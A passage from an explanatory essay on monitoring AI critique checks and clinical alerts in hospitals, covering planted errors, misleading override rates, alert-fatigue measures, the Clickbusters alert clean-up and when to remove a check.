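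Planted images become less informative as screeners improve or learn to recognise them. By the last half-year, when the average screener found more than 90% of them, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images. Some planted images also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 of them, and estimate that 34% had visible artefacts or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The model's own past mistakes are probably the best source of planted errors for AI advice.

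Planting known targets can improve performance as well as measure it. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing known targets into a search for letters (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. A hospital that planted only dosing errors might therefore train its doctors to look at doses and overlook a missed allergy.

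#### Whether a hospital could do the same

Planted errors should be used in drills and perhaps in non-urgent cases, but not in a real resuscitation. To keep a planted overdose from reaching the patient, the software would have to reveal the error and block the order as soon as the doctor responded. A fault in that step could kill the patient, and revealing the error also takes time.

Another obstacle is that each doctor would see few planted errors. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. If a doctor receives 20 AI recommendations per shift and the hospital plants errors at the same rate, she will need about 172 shifts to see 100 planted errors. A department of 50 doctors would see 61 planted errors in just over two shifts. A hospital could therefore monitor a department this way, but it would have little basis for judging individuals.

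### What an override rate leaves out

Once the system is in use, the override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it's easy to misread. Suppose a critique model raises 100 objections, 36 of which are right, and users override 80 of the 100.

| Which 20 objections users follow | Correct objections followed | Wrong objections followed |
|---|---|---|
| Only correct ones | 20 of 36 | 0 of 64 |
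| A random selection | 7 of 36 | 13 of 64 |
| Only wrong ones | 0 of 36 | 20 of 64 |

The override rate is 80% in every row, although the check benefits users in the top row and those in the bottom row would be better off without it, so the rate doesn't show whether the check helps. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same criticism of two common measures in AI experiments: how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right.

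Acceptance rates can be misleading in real data too. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first diagnosed ear images alone and then saw an AI's answer. They rejected it in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from theirs, and only 33 of those rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. Another 46 diagnoses changed from right to wrong after the clinicians saw the AI's answer, and in 33 of these the clinician and the AI had originally agreed. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer group of measures that covers only cases of initial disagreement, so it would miss 33 of these 46 errors.

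To sort overrides into appropriate and inappropriate ones, a hospital can review a sample:

1. Draw overrides at random, along with some objections that users followed. With 96 of each, the margin of error is at most about 10 points.
2. Give two specialists the information that was available at the time, but hide what the user did and how the patient fared. Knowing that the patient died would influence their judgement.
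3. Ask them, using criteria written in advance, whether the objection should have changed the plan. Allow "can't tell" as an answer.
4. Count an override as inappropriate if the objection was right and the user did nothing about it, even after closing the warning.

### Defining alert fatigue

Hospitals often blame alert fatigue for high override rates, but researchers have rarely said how to tell whether it is present. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition and found one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

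Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses below an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. For example, users might follow 60% of correct objections in the first two months and 40% half a year later. Reviewers would need about 95 correct objections from each period to detect a fall of that size reliably, and would have to rule out other causes, such as new staff or a heavier workload.

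The proposed measure is a clear improvement on the override rate. If the main model improves and more of the objections are wrong, users should override more of them, and the proposed measure wouldn't count that as fatigue. However, Ray and colleagues describe the proposal as hypothetical, and nobody has validated it.

It would also miss a check that users distrust from the first day, because their responses would show no decline. A junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues said that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that doctors didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

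### Monitoring that found bad alerts

A low total count can hide an alert that places a heavy burden on one person. *The Burden of a Highly Targeted Alert* (2025) describes a reminder about breast cancer survivors that appeared 3,550 times in 2023, which is few for a large health system. The hospital's team noticed it through a commercial measure called the Phrase Burden Index, found that every alert went to the same clinician, at almost ten a day, and switched it off. The alert almost never led to the desired action. The paper gives the rate as 0.00056%, but even one action in 3,550 alerts would be 0.028%. The percent sign is probably a mistake, since two actions would be 0.00056 as a fraction.

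Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where the patient died after the cabinet override, tried a broader clean-up in 2020. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe the programme, called Clickbusters. The hospital had 419 alerts that appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted 1.5% of them. The organisers ranked groups of related alerts by a burden score:

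burden = total appearances + 10 × overridden interruptions

The flu vaccine alerts appeared 39,740 times in the period measured, and users overrode 6,681 interruptions. Adding the number of appearances to 10 times the number of overridden interruptions gives a score of 106,550. The weight of 10 is arbitrary, and for urgent decisions it would make more sense to count the seconds that users lose.

Volunteers each chose an alert and reviewed it in ten steps, including reading its history, asking the people who saw it most, checking the medical evidence and testing any change. In two rounds of about three months, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 alone, changed 42 and switched off 10. Together, the changes and switch-offs reduced alert appearances by 71,227 a week, or about 15%.

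More than half of that reduction, 40,813 appearances, came from switching off a single alert about chronic care. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports a similar concentration at Mayo Clinic, where 11 of roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts caused nearly half of all overrides. A hospital can therefore start with its few worst alerts. With a critique model, it would first have to group the objections by type, because the model may word the same objection differently each time.

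The programme shows that a hospital can remove useless alerts quickly. McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts appeared, but they did not measure whether staff paid more attention to the remaining ones or whether patients did better.

Monitoring should also detect sudden changes. At Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023. Nobody had changed the software, so an investigation of the code alone would have found nothing wrong. The clinic had ended universal masking around that time, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who considered the matter outside their job.

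### Signs of failure

Some problems show up in the logs long before anyone is harmed.

| Sign | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Users close a 75-word critique within three seconds | They recognise the problem, or they aren't reading | See whether quick closers miss more planted errors. If so, cut the critique to one line |
| Almost every override has the same reason | It is first on the list, or the objection has the same flaw every time | Review a sample, then drop the question or fix the objection |
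| Staff switch the check off on busy shifts | It takes more time than they can spare | Time it on those shifts, then shorten it or limit it to high-risk cases |
| Critiques never change a decision | They arrive too late, users ignore them, or the plans are already sound | Compare arrival times with decision times, then plant errors in a drill |

Locking the switch would stop people from turning the check off, but they would probably find another way round it. The hospital should also record the decisions that staff make while the check is off. Otherwise the busiest shifts will be missing from the data, and the check will look faster and more popular than it is.

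### When to remove a check

A check can be worth keeping even if users often dismiss it. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians could postpone a pop-up about helping patients to stop smoking. Postponing it saved no time, partly because it came back. But clinicians responded far more often to the pop-up than to a version that didn't interrupt them, so the researchers advised against disabling it. They suggested waiting longer before it returns, or showing it at most two or three times per visit.

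A stronger reason is that the check never changes anything. If it runs on 300 cases without changing a decision, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a check that changed 1% of decisions would have changed at least one of the 300 with a probability of about 95%:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Using the figures from the break-even example, a check that adds ten seconds must improve at least 1% of decisions to be worthwhile, and this one almost certainly doesn't. The argument is weaker for a check against a rare disaster, such as a tenfold overdose, because the harm is much greater and 300 uneventful cases are weak evidence. The hospital should therefore plant that error in a drill before deciding.

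The designer should also remove a check if users catch no more planted errors with it than without it, provided the test was large enough to detect a worthwhile difference. A check should also be removed if its measured delay exceeds the break-even limit and the designer can't shorten it. The Clickbusters volunteers also asked whether the alert's subject still mattered and whether there was a better way to achieve its purpose. A check on drug doses may be unnecessary once the ordering software blocks impossible doses.

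It's safer to remove a check in stages. The hospital can switch it off for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare their decisions with those of the other half. The critique model can keep running in the background for everyone, which uses computing capacity but takes none of the users' time. Reviewers can read the objections that users no longer see, and restore the check if those objections reveal serious errors that nobody else is catching.
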